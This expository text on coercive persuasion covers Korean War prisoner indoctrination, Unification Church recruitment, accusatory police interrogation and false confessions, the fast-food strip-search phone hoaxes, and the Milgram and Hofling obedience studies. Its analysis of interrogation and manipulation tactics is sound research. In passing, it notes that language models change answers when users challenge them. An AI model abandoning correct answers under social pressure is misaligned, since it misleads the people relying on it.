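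Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare, according to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of American neuroscience in the Cold War. The confessions did much to convince Americans that the Communists had a new weapon against the mind. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, the sociologist Albert Biderman later argued that prisoners in Korea had behaved about as well as prisoners in other wars. He said some military officials had grossly exaggerated the amount of collaboration because they wanted stricter discipline.

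Far fewer men changed sides. At first 23 Americans refused to go home, but two changed their minds, leaving 21, according to figures in Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. Korean War Educator's *POW/MIA* puts the number who returned at 4,418, so about one survivor in 210 chose to stay with the Communists.

Even this small number is an uncertain measure of conversion. Some prisoners might have refused to go home because they feared a court martial, and others might have gone home with Communist beliefs that they kept to themselves. Refusal was also much more common among Chinese prisoners. *The Hijacked War*, a history of that dispute, reports that two-thirds of some 21,000 went to Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China. That figure alone does not prove that their captors had converted them.

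No matched camp had the same hunger and fear without the indoctrination, so nobody can calculate how much difference the indoctrination made. Even if it caused all 21 refusals of repatriation, it raised the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. Schein concluded from his interviews that the indoctrination was not very effective but that the control of prisoners' social life was. The Chinese broke up friendships and chains of command, and so got men to cooperate even though most of them had not changed their political beliefs.

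### What lasted after release

The civilians in Chinese prisons faced more intense and personal pressure than the soldiers, and nearly all of them confessed to something. Schein and colleagues found that prisoners who made similar confessions could have very different states of mind, which became easier to tell apart after the prisoners came home.

| Type of influence | In prison | After release |
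|---|---|---|
| None apparent | Refused to sign any confession | Held the same views, with more hostility to Communism |
| Changed psychological functioning | Admitted only real acts and shut out much of what was said | Felt confused, tense or emotionally numb |
| Limited compliance | Signed a confession they thought technically true and harmless to others | Felt little guilt; many resumed their careers |
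| Extensive compliance | Signed a confession they knew was false, to end the pressure | Hid from publicity or felt driven to explain themselves; often hated their captors |
| Attitude change that did not fit their other beliefs | Adopted Communist views and slogans | Praised their captors at first, then reconsidered within weeks or up to a year |
| Attitude change that became part of the person | Adopted new standards for judging themselves and society | Kept using those standards, sometimes with lasting inner conflict |

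Very few people fit the first row or the last two. The fifth row is closest to the popular picture of brainwashing, in which a person comes home reciting the enemy's slogans. But these beliefs did not last long once the person could check them against other information.

Lifton found much the same pattern. Only one of the 25 Westerners he studied, a Jesuit priest, was a lasting convert, and Lifton heard of one or possibly two more among scores of other former prisoners. After three or four years, most of the 25 spoke more harshly of Communism than they had before their arrest.

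The experience had changed them, however. Many still struggled with guilt and feared coming under total control again. Lifton thought that nobody who had been through prison thought reform ever entirely lost the worldview it taught. He based this partly on his interpretation of their unconscious feelings, which is harder to check than what they said about Communism. Many also believed the ordeal had made them more confident and more sensitive to others. Lifton's best guess was that this came from having reached their limits and survived, and he compared their relief to the well-being that people sometimes feel after other severe stress.

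These results are little evidence of how well thought reform worked on the Chinese population, its main target. Lifton's Chinese subjects were refugees, whom he described as essentially failures of the programme. People who stayed in China still lived among others who professed the same doctrine, so the new beliefs kept the social support that the Westerners lost when they left. An outsider could hardly tell whether such people believed what they said or had merely learned to say it.

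### Workshops of the Unification Church

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in 1954. By the 1970s it was attracting young people in Britain and the United States, who accepted Moon as the Messiah and sometimes agreed to marry a stranger he chose for them. Their parents often could not understand such a rapid change and suspected brainwashing.

The sociologist Eileen Barker of the London School of Economics started her research after a member of the church approached her. Barker (2011) recalls that he was worried because another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on media reports and the account of a disaffected former member. The church's cooperation gave Barker access that other researchers lacked, but it also exposed her to suspicion of being too close to her subjects.

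For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended one of the church's introductory workshops in 1979. Although they had been interested enough to attend, 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week. According to the economist Laurence Iannaccone, whose summary appears in Wikipedia's article on the book, 5% were still full-time members after a year. By 1981 fewer than 4% remained. Iannaccone adds that of everyone who visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 were members two years later.

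Barker also compared members with people who had attended a workshop but not joined, and with people of similar age and background who had no connection with the church. Barker found that weak or suggestible people more often decided against joining or left soon afterwards. Such people should have been especially common among those who joined if the workshops overpowered them. Those who stayed tended to be idealistic, with a strong sense of duty and a wish to belong to something larger than themselves.

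Critics of the church, however, looked at the same figures and found it remarkable that a short workshop could lead nearly 4% of those present into years of membership. They said that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when called, and that those people then went back to their jobs and families. The critics' point is reasonable, because a method can have a large effect even if it fails with most people. But a stadium rally is a poor control for a workshop whose guests had agreed to spend a night with a religious group. A fair comparison would need similar people at a similar gathering without the church's methods, and nobody made that comparison.

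The workshops put some pressure on people. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter observed one at which leaders discouraged conversation that strayed from the programme. The leaders placed enough members in each small discussion group to stifle disagreement, often before anyone had voiced it. In the San Francisco area, recruiters generally hid what they were inviting people to.

In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent under an assumed identity at one of the Californian camps. She expected to see brainwashing and did not, but she was surprised by how strongly the members' subtle social influence affected her. One visit cannot show how often this happened to others, but it suggests that people can feel such influence even when they are looking out for it.

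### The dispute over brainwashing

The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, who treated many former members of such groups, saw their methods as a development of thought reform. In her view, a group does not need to lock people in if it can use affection, guilt and deception. People cannot freely choose to join when they do not know who is running the weekend or that the organisers plan to change them. She estimated that about 75% of recruits were psychologically normal, which is consistent with her belief that people joined because of the groups' tactics. But in Galanter's questionnaire study of 237 church members, 30% had previously sought professional help for emotional problems.

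Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* that the newer groups could do more psychological damage than the Chinese programmes, because the groups attacked a person's basic sense of self, while the Chinese had mainly attacked political and social opinions. This contrast is hard to reconcile with Schein's interviews, in which prisoners described intense attacks on their character and self-image.

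The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the theory, in which brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members, not to recruit them. People already deeply involved in a group may come to depend on it so completely that leaving seems emotionally impossible. Low rates of joining don't count against this version. Barker's figures show that more than half of those who joined for over a week left within two years, so leaving was possible for many ordinary members. But the figures are weaker evidence about people who stayed for decades, or about groups that isolate their members more than the Unification Church did.

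Barker thought people joined when the church offered what they were already looking for. Members influenced the guests, sometimes dishonestly, but the guests could still decide, and most decided to leave. She did not think a surprising or unwise choice was evidence that someone else had made it.

In *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, the sociologist James Richardson also asked who benefited from the theory. He pointed out that parents could blame the group for a child's decision, therapists could treat the supposed victims, and rival religious leaders could discredit a competitor. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, saw the accusation as a cover for conflicts between new movements and the institutions they threatened. These motives may explain why the theory became popular, but they do not make it false. Its supporters could just as easily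 have questioned the motives of scholars who relied on a church for access.

The brainwashing theory became popular. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* cites a survey of 1,000 New York residents, taken before Moon's trial for tax evasion, in which 43% agreed that brainwashing is required to make someone leave organised religion for a cult. Lawyers could therefore expect some jurors to believe the theory before hearing any evidence.

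In the 1980s Singer chaired a task force of the American Psychological Association on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the group's report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said that it had too little information to take a position on the question, but opponents of the brainwashing theory often cite its decision as a rejection of the theory itself.

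Arguments about coercive persuasion had mixed results in court. Lifton testified about it at the 1976 trial of Patty Hearst, an heiress who had robbed a bank with the group that kidnapped her, but the jury convicted her. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed two former members of the Unification Church to sue it for fraud because recruiters had hidden the church's identity from them. Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman*, a federal judge prevented Singer and Ofshe from using their theory to support an insanity defence. The judge found that scientists did not generally accept the theory as an account of religious groups that use no physical force.

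A court can decide whether a recruiter lied without deciding whether the recruit lost the power to choose. The Unification Church still faces legal problems over specific misconduct of this kind. In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered its Japanese branch to dissolve because members had used unlawful methods to obtain donations.

### Time and company

Interrogators usually needed a long time, even when they controlled almost everything around a prisoner. One man Schein and colleagues interviewed made his first false confession about four months after his arrest, hoping it would get him released. The American who remembered the starved man resisted for two years before accepting that he was guilty. The colleges that put Chinese intellectuals through thought reform without imprisoning them generally ran courses of six months to a year. In-context learning, by contrast, can change a language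 model's behaviour within a single conversation.

The Unification Church had much less time. A weekend was enough to interest a few people, but full-time members lived and worked among believers, who could keep answering their doubts and rewarding their commitment. The prisons used force to keep people in such company, while the church had to persuade them to stay. Force produced far more outward compliance, and nearly every civilian prisoner confessed to something, but it did not reliably produce belief. Prisoners who complied only to get out had no reason to keep pretending at home.

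Schein and colleagues expected the few prisoners who had changed more deeply to keep their new beliefs if they found people at home who shared the values they had learned in prison, such as unselfishness and working for a greater cause.

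## Police interrogation and false confession

Police officers usually have much less time with a suspect than Chinese prison officials had with their prisoners. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that most interrogations in the United States and Britain last between half an hour and two hours. Officers also have a narrower aim. They want the suspect to admit to a crime rather than adopt a new political outlook, and innocent people sometimes confess.

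The paper updates a 2010 review for the American Psychology-Law Society and draws on case records, observations of real interrogations and experiments. Several of its seven authors are assessing experiments they ran or tests they devised, but their main conclusions have wide support among specialists. Kassin led a survey of 87 confession researchers, 94% of whom thought the finding that lying to suspects about evidence endangers innocent people was reliable enough to present in court.

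### How an accusatory interrogation works

The most influential American interrogation method is the Reid technique, which John Reid began developing in the 1940s. It starts with an interview in which the investigator decides whether the person is lying, partly from signs such as slouching or looking away. These signs are poor evidence of lying. People correctly tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and training hardly helps. An innocent person who seems nervous can therefore end up in the second stage, in which the investigator assumes guilt and tries to get a confession.

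The investigator first isolates the suspect in a small, bare, windowless room, away from family and friends. The investigator then confidently accuses the suspect of the crime, interrupts denials and rejects alibis.

The investigator may support the accusation by citing evidence, and in much of the United States police can lie to an adult about that evidence, for example by saying that his fingerprints were at the scene or that he failed a lie-detector test. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of deception in 1969. England, Germany and Japan are among the countries that ban it, and since 2021 ten American states have passed laws against deceiving minors during interrogation.

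Once denial seems hopeless, the investigator uses minimisation to make the consequences of confessing seem less serious. The investigator sympathises with the suspect and offers excuses, for instance that anyone with a family and such low pay might have stolen. This leads up to a question whose two answers both admit the act, such as whether the suspect is a cold-blooded killer or had an accident. American courts generally reject confessions that police obtain by openly promising leniency, but minimisation can suggest leniency without a promise. When Kassin and a colleague had people read a murder interrogation in which the detective blamed the victim, the readers expected a lighter sentence, as if the detective had promised one.

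Confession then offers relief, because the questioning will stop and the suspect may hope to sleep, make a phone call or go home. The investigator shifts the balance of pressures that Lewin described, but over hours instead of months.

After the first admission, the investigator seeks a full account of the crime. Innocent people can give convincing ones. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 66 false confessions in cases that DNA evidence later overturned, and 62 contained accurate details that the public did not know. Some suspects had heard the details elsewhere, while others had learned them from the police, who revealed them, sometimes unintentionally, through leading questions or photographs of the scene.

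An investigator's belief in a suspect's guilt can also make the suspect act in ways that seem to confirm it. In one experiment, Kassin and colleagues had volunteers question people about a mock theft. Those led to expect guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder. Their suspects sounded more defensive on tape, and listeners more often judged them guilty, even when they were innocent.

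### Voluntary, compliant and internalised confessions

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from the police. After Charles Lindbergh's baby son was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people confessed. Some people who do this want attention or punishment, but many are protecting someone. In one study, 17% of young people in detention said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

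Someone who makes a compliant false confession knows it is untrue but wants the interrogation to end. In 1989, after lengthy questioning, five teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each described his own part as smaller than the others' and expected to go home afterwards. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

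In an internalised false confession, an innocent person comes to believe that they committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten and dying in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test could not be wrong. He said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Eventually he described a vivid memory of cutting her throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but the authorities released and exonerated him soon afterwards.

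Reilly still disapproved of murder, but the police had changed what he believed about his own past, and he reasoned sensibly enough from that false premise. The American prisoner in China who remembered the starved man had instead changed his standards.

Internalised confessions often do not last, so some researchers prefer to call them "persuaded". In one exception, four people in Nebraska confessed to a murder after police told them that evidence implicated them and a police psychologist suggested they had repressed the memory. When DNA cleared them 20 years later, two still had vivid memories of committing it.

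### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a test of how readily people give way under questioning. An interviewer reads out a short story, asks the person to recall it, and then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. If the story has no dog, for instance, a misleading question might ask what colour the dog was. The "yield" score is the number of misleading suggestions the person accepts.

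The interviewer then tells the person firmly that they have made mistakes and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. The "shift" score is the number of answers that change. The interviewer gives everyone this criticism, even people who answered well, so a changed answer is not necessarily a correction. Language models also change answers when users challenge them, and shift is the closest human measure of that tendency.

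The two scores measure partly different weaknesses. Yield depends mostly on memory and other cognitive abilities, while shift is more closely related to anxiety and low self-esteem. Someone with an excellent memory may therefore resist a misleading question but abandon the right answer when an authority figure disapproves of it.

People who score high on suggestibility seem more likely to confess falsely, but the link is stronger in field studies than in experiments. Otgaar and colleagues pooled both kinds of study in 2021 and found that false confessors scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than others in field studies and 0.33 higher in experiments. Field researchers often cannot be sure that a confession was false, whereas experimenters know the truth but can apply only mild pressure. The real difference could be anywhere between the two figures.

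### Accusing people of crashing a computer

In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, which reported the first experiment to produce false confessions in a laboratory. Students typed letters that another person read aloud, either slowly or quickly. The experimenter had warned them not to press a certain key because it would crash the computer. The computer then crashed although nobody had pressed that key, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing it.

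At first all the students denied it. The person who read the letters was secretly working for the experimenters. She told some students she had seen them press the key and others that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then asked the student to sign a confession.

To find out whether students believed the confessions they had signed, the researchers had someone in the waiting room ask them what had happened. Students were counted as believing the confession if they said, without qualification, that they had ruined the program. The experimenter later asked students to reconstruct the accident, and some invented details, such as which part of the hand had hit the key.

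| Condition | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no false witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no false witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Across both typing speeds, the false witness raised the share of students who signed from 48% to 94%. That is a large effect for one sentence from a stranger, and it took only minutes. But nearly half the students signed without a false witness, so the accusation and the request for a signature account for many of the signatures.

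Typing speed mattered because a student typing quickly might well have hit a key without noticing, which made a witness's word reasonable evidence. Real suspects, by contrast, usually know whether they stabbed someone. The experiment is therefore a better model of cases like Reilly's, in which police persuade suspects to distrust their memories, than of cases in which suspects remain certain of their innocence.

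### Accusing people of cheating

*Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people knew whether they were guilty. Each student had a partner who was secretly part of the research team, and the two were supposed to solve some logic problems together and others alone. The partner asked half the students for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most gave her the answer. She didn't ask the rest, so they broke no rule.

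An experimenter who did not know which students had cheated then accused each student of sharing answers. He said that the professor was annoyed and might treat it as cheating, and asked the student to sign an admission. With some students he also used minimisation, saying for example that they surely hadn't realised how serious it was. He offered some a deal that let them keep their credit for the day but required them to return for another session without further credit. If they refused, he would call the professor in, and he implied that this would make things worse. Some students received both tactics and some received neither.

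The researchers recruited 330 students and analysed 296. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes that half of all suspects are guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | True confessions per false one | Share of confessions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 82% |
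| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 | 67% |

Together, the two tactics nearly doubled the confession rate among guilty students, but they also made innocent students seven times as likely to confess. The rate rose by 41 percentage points among the guilty and 37 among the innocent, so the combined pressure affected both groups almost equally. An interrogator who looked only at the guilty students would miss this and think the tactics worked very well. A confession made without either tactic was strong evidence of cheating, but with both tactics, a third of confessions would be false.

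A confession is even weaker evidence if the police question people on a hunch. Suppose only one suspect in five is guilty. On Russano and colleagues' figures, about 66% of confessions would be true if the police used neither tactic, but only 34% would be true if they used both. Kassin and colleagues therefore want police to have real evidence against someone before interrogating them.

The exact ratios are uncertain. Each group had about 37 students, so the 6% in the second column is only about two people, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio of 7.7 considerably. The researchers also found no statistically reliable evidence that the two tactics together did more than their separate effects would predict. The evidence that confessions rose with each tactic is much stronger.

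Only innocent students said they felt more pressure when the experimenter used minimisation, and the deal did not reliably change how much pressure either group reported. People may therefore give in to a tactic without recognising it as pressure.

### Replications and the objection about stakes

Other researchers have repeated the computer experiment with children, with sleep-deprived adults and with a financial penalty for confessing, and false evidence still increased confessions. Nash and Wade (2009) used doctored video that appeared to show participants taking money from the bank in a gambling game. All of the participants confessed, and most came to believe they had taken the money.

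Catlin and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2023 and found that, compared with direct questioning, false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.9 and minimisation by 2.6. The odds are the number of people who falsely confess divided by the number who don't.

Critics object that a student who signs a form about a computer or a logic problem risks very little, while a murder suspect risks decades in prison. This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory confession rates to police stations. Russano and colleagues expected fewer people to confess in real cases.

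But real interrogators can also apply far more pressure. Russano's experimenter repeated his script at most three times, and anyone who asked to leave could go. In Drizin and Leo's study of 125 proven false confessions, the interrogations of known length averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. Experimenters cannot ethically combine such high stakes with so much pressure. Their experiments can show which tactics lead innocent people to confess, but case records are needed to show that this also happens when the consequences are serious.

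### False confessions among people later exonerated

A Missouri court convicted Sandra Hemme of a 1980 murder solely because of false confessions she had made in a state psychiatric hospital, while heavily medicated and in severe pain. No witness or physical evidence connected her to the crime. She had served 43 years when she was exonerated in December 2024, according to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

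The usual figure for how often false confessions happen comes from the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*, which covers the first 375 DNA exonerations, up to 2020. False confessions played a part in 29% of them, including cases in which a co-defendant confessed and implicated the exonerated person. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has since extended the list to 455 people and counts more than 100 cases with false confessions, or at least 22%.

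Broader lists of exonerations show lower rates of false confession. The National Registry of Exonerations includes people cleared by any kind of evidence, and 13% of the more than 3,600 people on it had themselves confessed. For exonerations in 2024 alone, the share was 15% (MSUToday, 2025). Europe's registry is much smaller and has a higher share, according to The Justice Gap's *More than a third of wrongful conviction cases features a false confession* (December 2026).

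These figures are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they cannot show what proportion of confessions are false. DNA cases are unusual because they tend to involve rape or murder, and few crimes leave DNA to test. The lists omit people whom prosecutors released before trial and innocent people still in prison. The lists do show that people falsely confess to the most serious crimes and that courts believe those confessions.

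### Who is most at risk

Young people are heavily overrepresented among false confessors. Of the false confessors in the Innocence Project's 375 cases, 49% were 21 or younger when arrested and 31% were 18 or younger. Police may question more young people, so experiments are needed to isolate the effect of age. When Redlich and Goodman repeated the computer test, participants aged 12 to 16 signed false confessions more readily than those aged 18 to 26, especially when shown false evidence. By about 15, adolescents make simple decisions as well as adults in calm conditions, but they do worse in emotionally charged situations such as interrogations.

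Lack of sleep makes it harder to think ahead and easier to accept a misleading suggestion. Frenda and colleagues kept some participants awake overnight and let others sleep, then falsely accused them all of crashing a computer. Those kept awake were more likely to sign a confession. Across all participants, those who felt very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of signing. A long interrogation makes a tired suspect more likely to give in as the night goes on.

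People with intellectual disabilities may not understand their rights or follow complicated questions, and they are overrepresented in proven and disputed false confessions. This evidence comes mostly from case records and is weaker than the experimental evidence on age and sleep.

Being innocent can also put a suspect at risk. In a mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent people gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty people. Most of the innocent people said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Perillo and Kassin then found that innocent people were more likely to confess to crashing the computer when the experimenter said the computer had recorded their keystrokes. This reassured them because they expected the recording to clear them later.

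A suspect may trust the investigation to correct a false confession, and Orne's students in Sydney showed a similar trust when they put their hands in acid. But the suspect may be wrong, because police often stop investigating once they have a confession, and other evidence can change to fit it. In one experiment, 95% of people who had been with an accused woman at the time of a theft stood by her alibi after hearing that she denied the theft, but only 45% did so after hearing that she had confessed.

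### Recording and non-accusatory interviewing

Nine American states required police to record interrogations in 2010, and 30 do now, for some or all crimes. Police once feared that cameras would silence suspects. Kassin and colleagues tested this with 122 real suspects in a small city by telling a randomly chosen group that they were on camera. No one in that group refused to continue, and they were just as likely to confess as the other suspects. In a separate test with a staged crime, officers who knew about the camera used less minimisation.

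Recording also lets others see where the details in a confession came from. The detective James Trainum watched his recording of an interrogation years after the suspect's exoneration and discovered that he had unwittingly shown her the evidence she later described. But a recording helps only if people recognise the pressure in it. Police in Idaho recorded the lie-detector sessions in which they repeatedly gave Christopher Tapp false results, and he still spent 20 years in prison for a murder he did not commit.

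England has changed how police interview suspects. Since 1986, the law has required police to record interviews, allow suspects eight hours of continuous rest in any 24, and have an independent adult support young or vulnerable suspects. But officers kept using tactics much like the American ones until serious miscarriages of justice led to a new national training programme in 1992. The programme teaches officers to plan the interview, explain its purpose, ask for a full account and check it against what they know. They can still challenge contradictions with real evidence, and they often withhold that evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. Later studies of recorded interviews found less confrontation.

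Some American organisations have made similar changes. In 2017 Wicklander-Zulawski, a large training company, stopped teaching the Reid technique because of the risk of false confessions, and the FBI has adopted training standards that draw on the newer research. How many false confessions these changes have prevented is unknown, because nobody knows how many there were before.

The experiments suggest that police would lose little by switching from accusatory interrogations to information-gathering interviews. In Catlin and colleagues' analysis, accusatory methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.8 and the odds of a true one by 0.56, compared with information-gathering interviews. If an information-gathering interview drew confessions from 50% of guilty people and 10% of innocent ones, an accusatory interrogation would draw them from about 36% and 30%. In Russano's experiment,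 the interrogator got more true confessions by adding pressure to an accusation, but he might have got more still if he had not started with an accusation.

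## Telephone impostors, phishing and false authority

Between 1994 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants across the United States, said he was a police officer and told managers that one of their employees was a thief. He then directed them to detain and strip-search the employee while he stayed on the line. Unlike a real interrogator, he could only talk to people and had no control over the room or power to arrest anyone.

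By April 2004, Dan Jablonski, a private investigator and former FBI agent, had documented about 70 such calls from lawsuits, newspapers and police reports, according to CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer*. He thought there had been more. Restaurant companies were often too embarrassed to publicise the calls, so police forces took years to notice that the calls were connected.

### The call to Mount Washington

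On 9 April 2004, Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, answered a call from a man who said he was investigating the theft of a purse. He described a suspect, and Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee. He also claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line, according to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006).

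Summers told Ogborn that she could let her managers search her in the office or go to the police station under arrest. Ogborn agreed to the search. She emptied her pockets and gave up her phone and car keys, then gave up her clothes one instruction at a time. Another assistant manager gave her an apron to cover herself. Ogborn kept objecting and asking to leave.

The restaurant was busy, so the caller told Summers to find someone to watch Ogborn. She fetched a cook, Jason Bradley, who spoke to the caller for a few minutes, told Summers the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. For nearly two hours Nix followed the caller's instructions, which included beating and sexually assaulting Ogborn. Summers came in only briefly and learned of the assaults later.

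After Nix left, Summers asked a maintenance worker, Thomas Simms, to take over. Simms refused too, and told her what the caller had asked him to do. This time Summers phoned the manager who was supposedly on the other line, and the manager said she had been asleep. The call had lasted more than three hours.

Nix received a five-year prison sentence. McDonald's dismissed Summers, who accepted a misdemeanour conviction without admitting guilt. Police traced the call to a payphone in Florida and charged a prison guard, David Stewart, but a jury acquitted him. Reports of such calls stopped after his arrest, though nobody has proved who made the calls.

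### What the caller supplied and what exposed him

The caller's pretext made a bizarre request look like part of a police investigation, and the threat of arrest gave people a reason to hurry. He began with small requests, such as emptying pockets, and each went only a little further than the last. He also stayed on the phone, so nobody had a quiet moment to think or a free line to call the police.

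The caller got some of his information from the people he was deceiving. In October 2003 he called an Applebee's restaurant near Salt Lake City collect and asked the employee who answered to name and describe all the waitresses, then chose one of them to be the suspect. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) reports that he threatened the other employees with arrest if they did not search her.

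The small steps may help explain why Summers went so far. Bradley and Simms had not taken the earlier steps, and both refused when they heard on the phone what the caller wanted. But Nix also arrived partway through, and he obeyed. His fiancée had told him the caller was a policeman, which may have mattered more than the steps. Three people's behaviour in one office is too little evidence to separate these explanations.

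Bradley's refusal protected only him, because the caller could still ask for someone else and Bradley told neither the police nor the store's manager. Simms's refusal led Summers to check one of the caller's claims, which a single phone call disproved. Judge Acree (2009), in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, credits Simms and several other employees with together recognising the call as a fraud. In both accounts, the caller lost control when people compared what he had told them with another source.

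Summers said she had thought the caller was a police officer and that she was doing the right thing. She had a legal interest in saying so, but her behaviour supports her, because she turned against the caller once she knew he had lied about the manager. Nix also said he had thought he was following an officer's orders, but that belief explains less of what he did, because no genuine investigation could have made a sexual assault acceptable. He told the court that he felt the caller "had control of his mind". People have said the same of hypnotists, and his statement is no better evidence of a special power than theirs.

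The authorities disagreed about how much blame the managers deserved. Police in Massachusetts decided not to charge those who had obeyed the caller, whom they regarded as victims too. The sheriff in a similar Arizona case called such managers "ignorant" and said they should face charges if the facts warranted it. A Texas manager paid a $500 fine, and a South Dakota jury acquitted another manager of kidnapping and rape.

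### How many restaurants refused

The caller succeeded at more than thirty McDonald's restaurants alone, according to Acree. Nobody knows how many restaurants hung up on him. Failed calls led to no injuries or lawsuits and little news coverage, so most of them would be missing from Jablonski's sources.

According to one police report, the caller tried three Applebee's restaurants in the Salt Lake City area, and employees at two of them did not take him seriously. Three restaurants are too few to estimate a national compliance rate, though one in three would be alarming for such an extreme request. A sheriff's deputy told Deseret News that people fell for the hoax more often than not, but she too would have heard mainly about the calls that worked.

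A central question in Ogborn's lawsuit was whether a warning would have helped. McDonald's lawyers had known about the earlier calls for years. The court found enough evidence to conclude that the company had deliberately chosen not to train or warn its restaurants, and that training or warning them would have prevented further successful hoaxes. The jury held McDonald's and the unknown caller equally responsible for the damage. It awarded Ogborn about $6.1 million, and the appeals court upheld the award.

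McDonald's disputed this. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company said it had given managers guidance about such hoaxes several times before 2004. Its training manual stated that no legitimate police force would ask employees to conduct such a search. None of the Mount Washington employees whom ABC News interviewed remembered reading it, so putting a warning in the manual evidently did not ensure that employees would remember it during a call. The jury was judging the company's negligence, however, and no one has compared restaurants that were warned with restaurants that were not.

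### Milgram's experiments

Experts who testified in Ogborn's case agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) is the best-known evidence for this. Milgram told each subject that they were helping with a study of learning. They had to give another person a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, using a row of 30 switches labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. Of the 40 subjects, 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

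Milgram recalls in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected most subjects to stop at 150 volts and only about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. Their mistake is relevant to the strip-search calls because readers also tend to feel certain that they would have hung up.

The 65% figure comes from one version of the experiment. Milgram described 18 in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, and the results varied widely. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot study in which the learner made no sound, and also when the subject only assisted while someone else pressed the switch. With the learner in the same room, 40% obeyed fully. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about one in five did, and some subjects secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported. When the subject sat beside two supposed fellow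 volunteers who refused to go on, only four of 40 continued to the end.

Ogborn's managers were in some ways in the situation where Milgram's subjects obeyed most. Summers kept Ogborn in the office but left most of what happened there to others, much like the subjects who did not press the switch. But the caller gave his orders by phone, and Milgram's experimenter had much less influence when he did the same. The caller may have made up for this with constant instructions, since he asked for reports and would have noticed if people had stopped. He also kept open refusals from adding up. Bradley walked out alone and the caller promptly replaced him, whereas Milgram's subjects watched two people refuse and stay in the room.

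Psychologists still argue about why Milgram's subjects continued. Milgram thought they stopped seeing themselves as responsible and carried out the experimenter's wishes against their own judgment. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the subjects identified with the experimenter and his science, and continued because they believed the research was worthwhile enough to justify the harm.

One argument for the second view comes from the experimenter's script. When a subject hesitated, he first asked them to continue, then said that the experiment required it, and then that it was essential. Only his last line, that they had no other choice, was a direct order. In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, every subject who heard this order refused. If subjects were simply obeying, it should have been the most effective line. But the experimenter used it only on people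 who had already resisted three times, so they may have been the hardest to persuade whatever he said.

Another possibility, raised by Orne, is that subjects may have trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm, as the students in Sydney did when they reached for the snake. Many of Milgram's subjects sweated and trembled, so they can hardly have been certain that the shocks were harmless, but people can be frightened and still half expect that someone has taken precautions.

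Orne's explanation does not easily apply to the restaurant hoaxes. Summers and Nix had not volunteered for a study, and nothing about the manager's office suggested that scientists were keeping Ogborn safe. The hoaxes were therefore closer than any laboratory study to the realistic test Orne wanted, although they had no control group.

### Nurses who took orders by telephone

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues ran a fairly realistic test of whether nurses would obey a stranger on the telephone. A man using the name of a doctor the nurses didn't know called 22 hospital wards, each when a nurse was alone, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the hospital did not allow doctors to prescribe by telephone. Astroten was actually a harmless sugar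 preparation. Of the 22 nurses, 21 started to carry out the order, and an observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

Hofling and colleagues also described the situation to nurses who had not taken part and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 said they would not give the drug. Like the psychiatrists who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment, these nurses underestimated how much the situation would affect someone in it.

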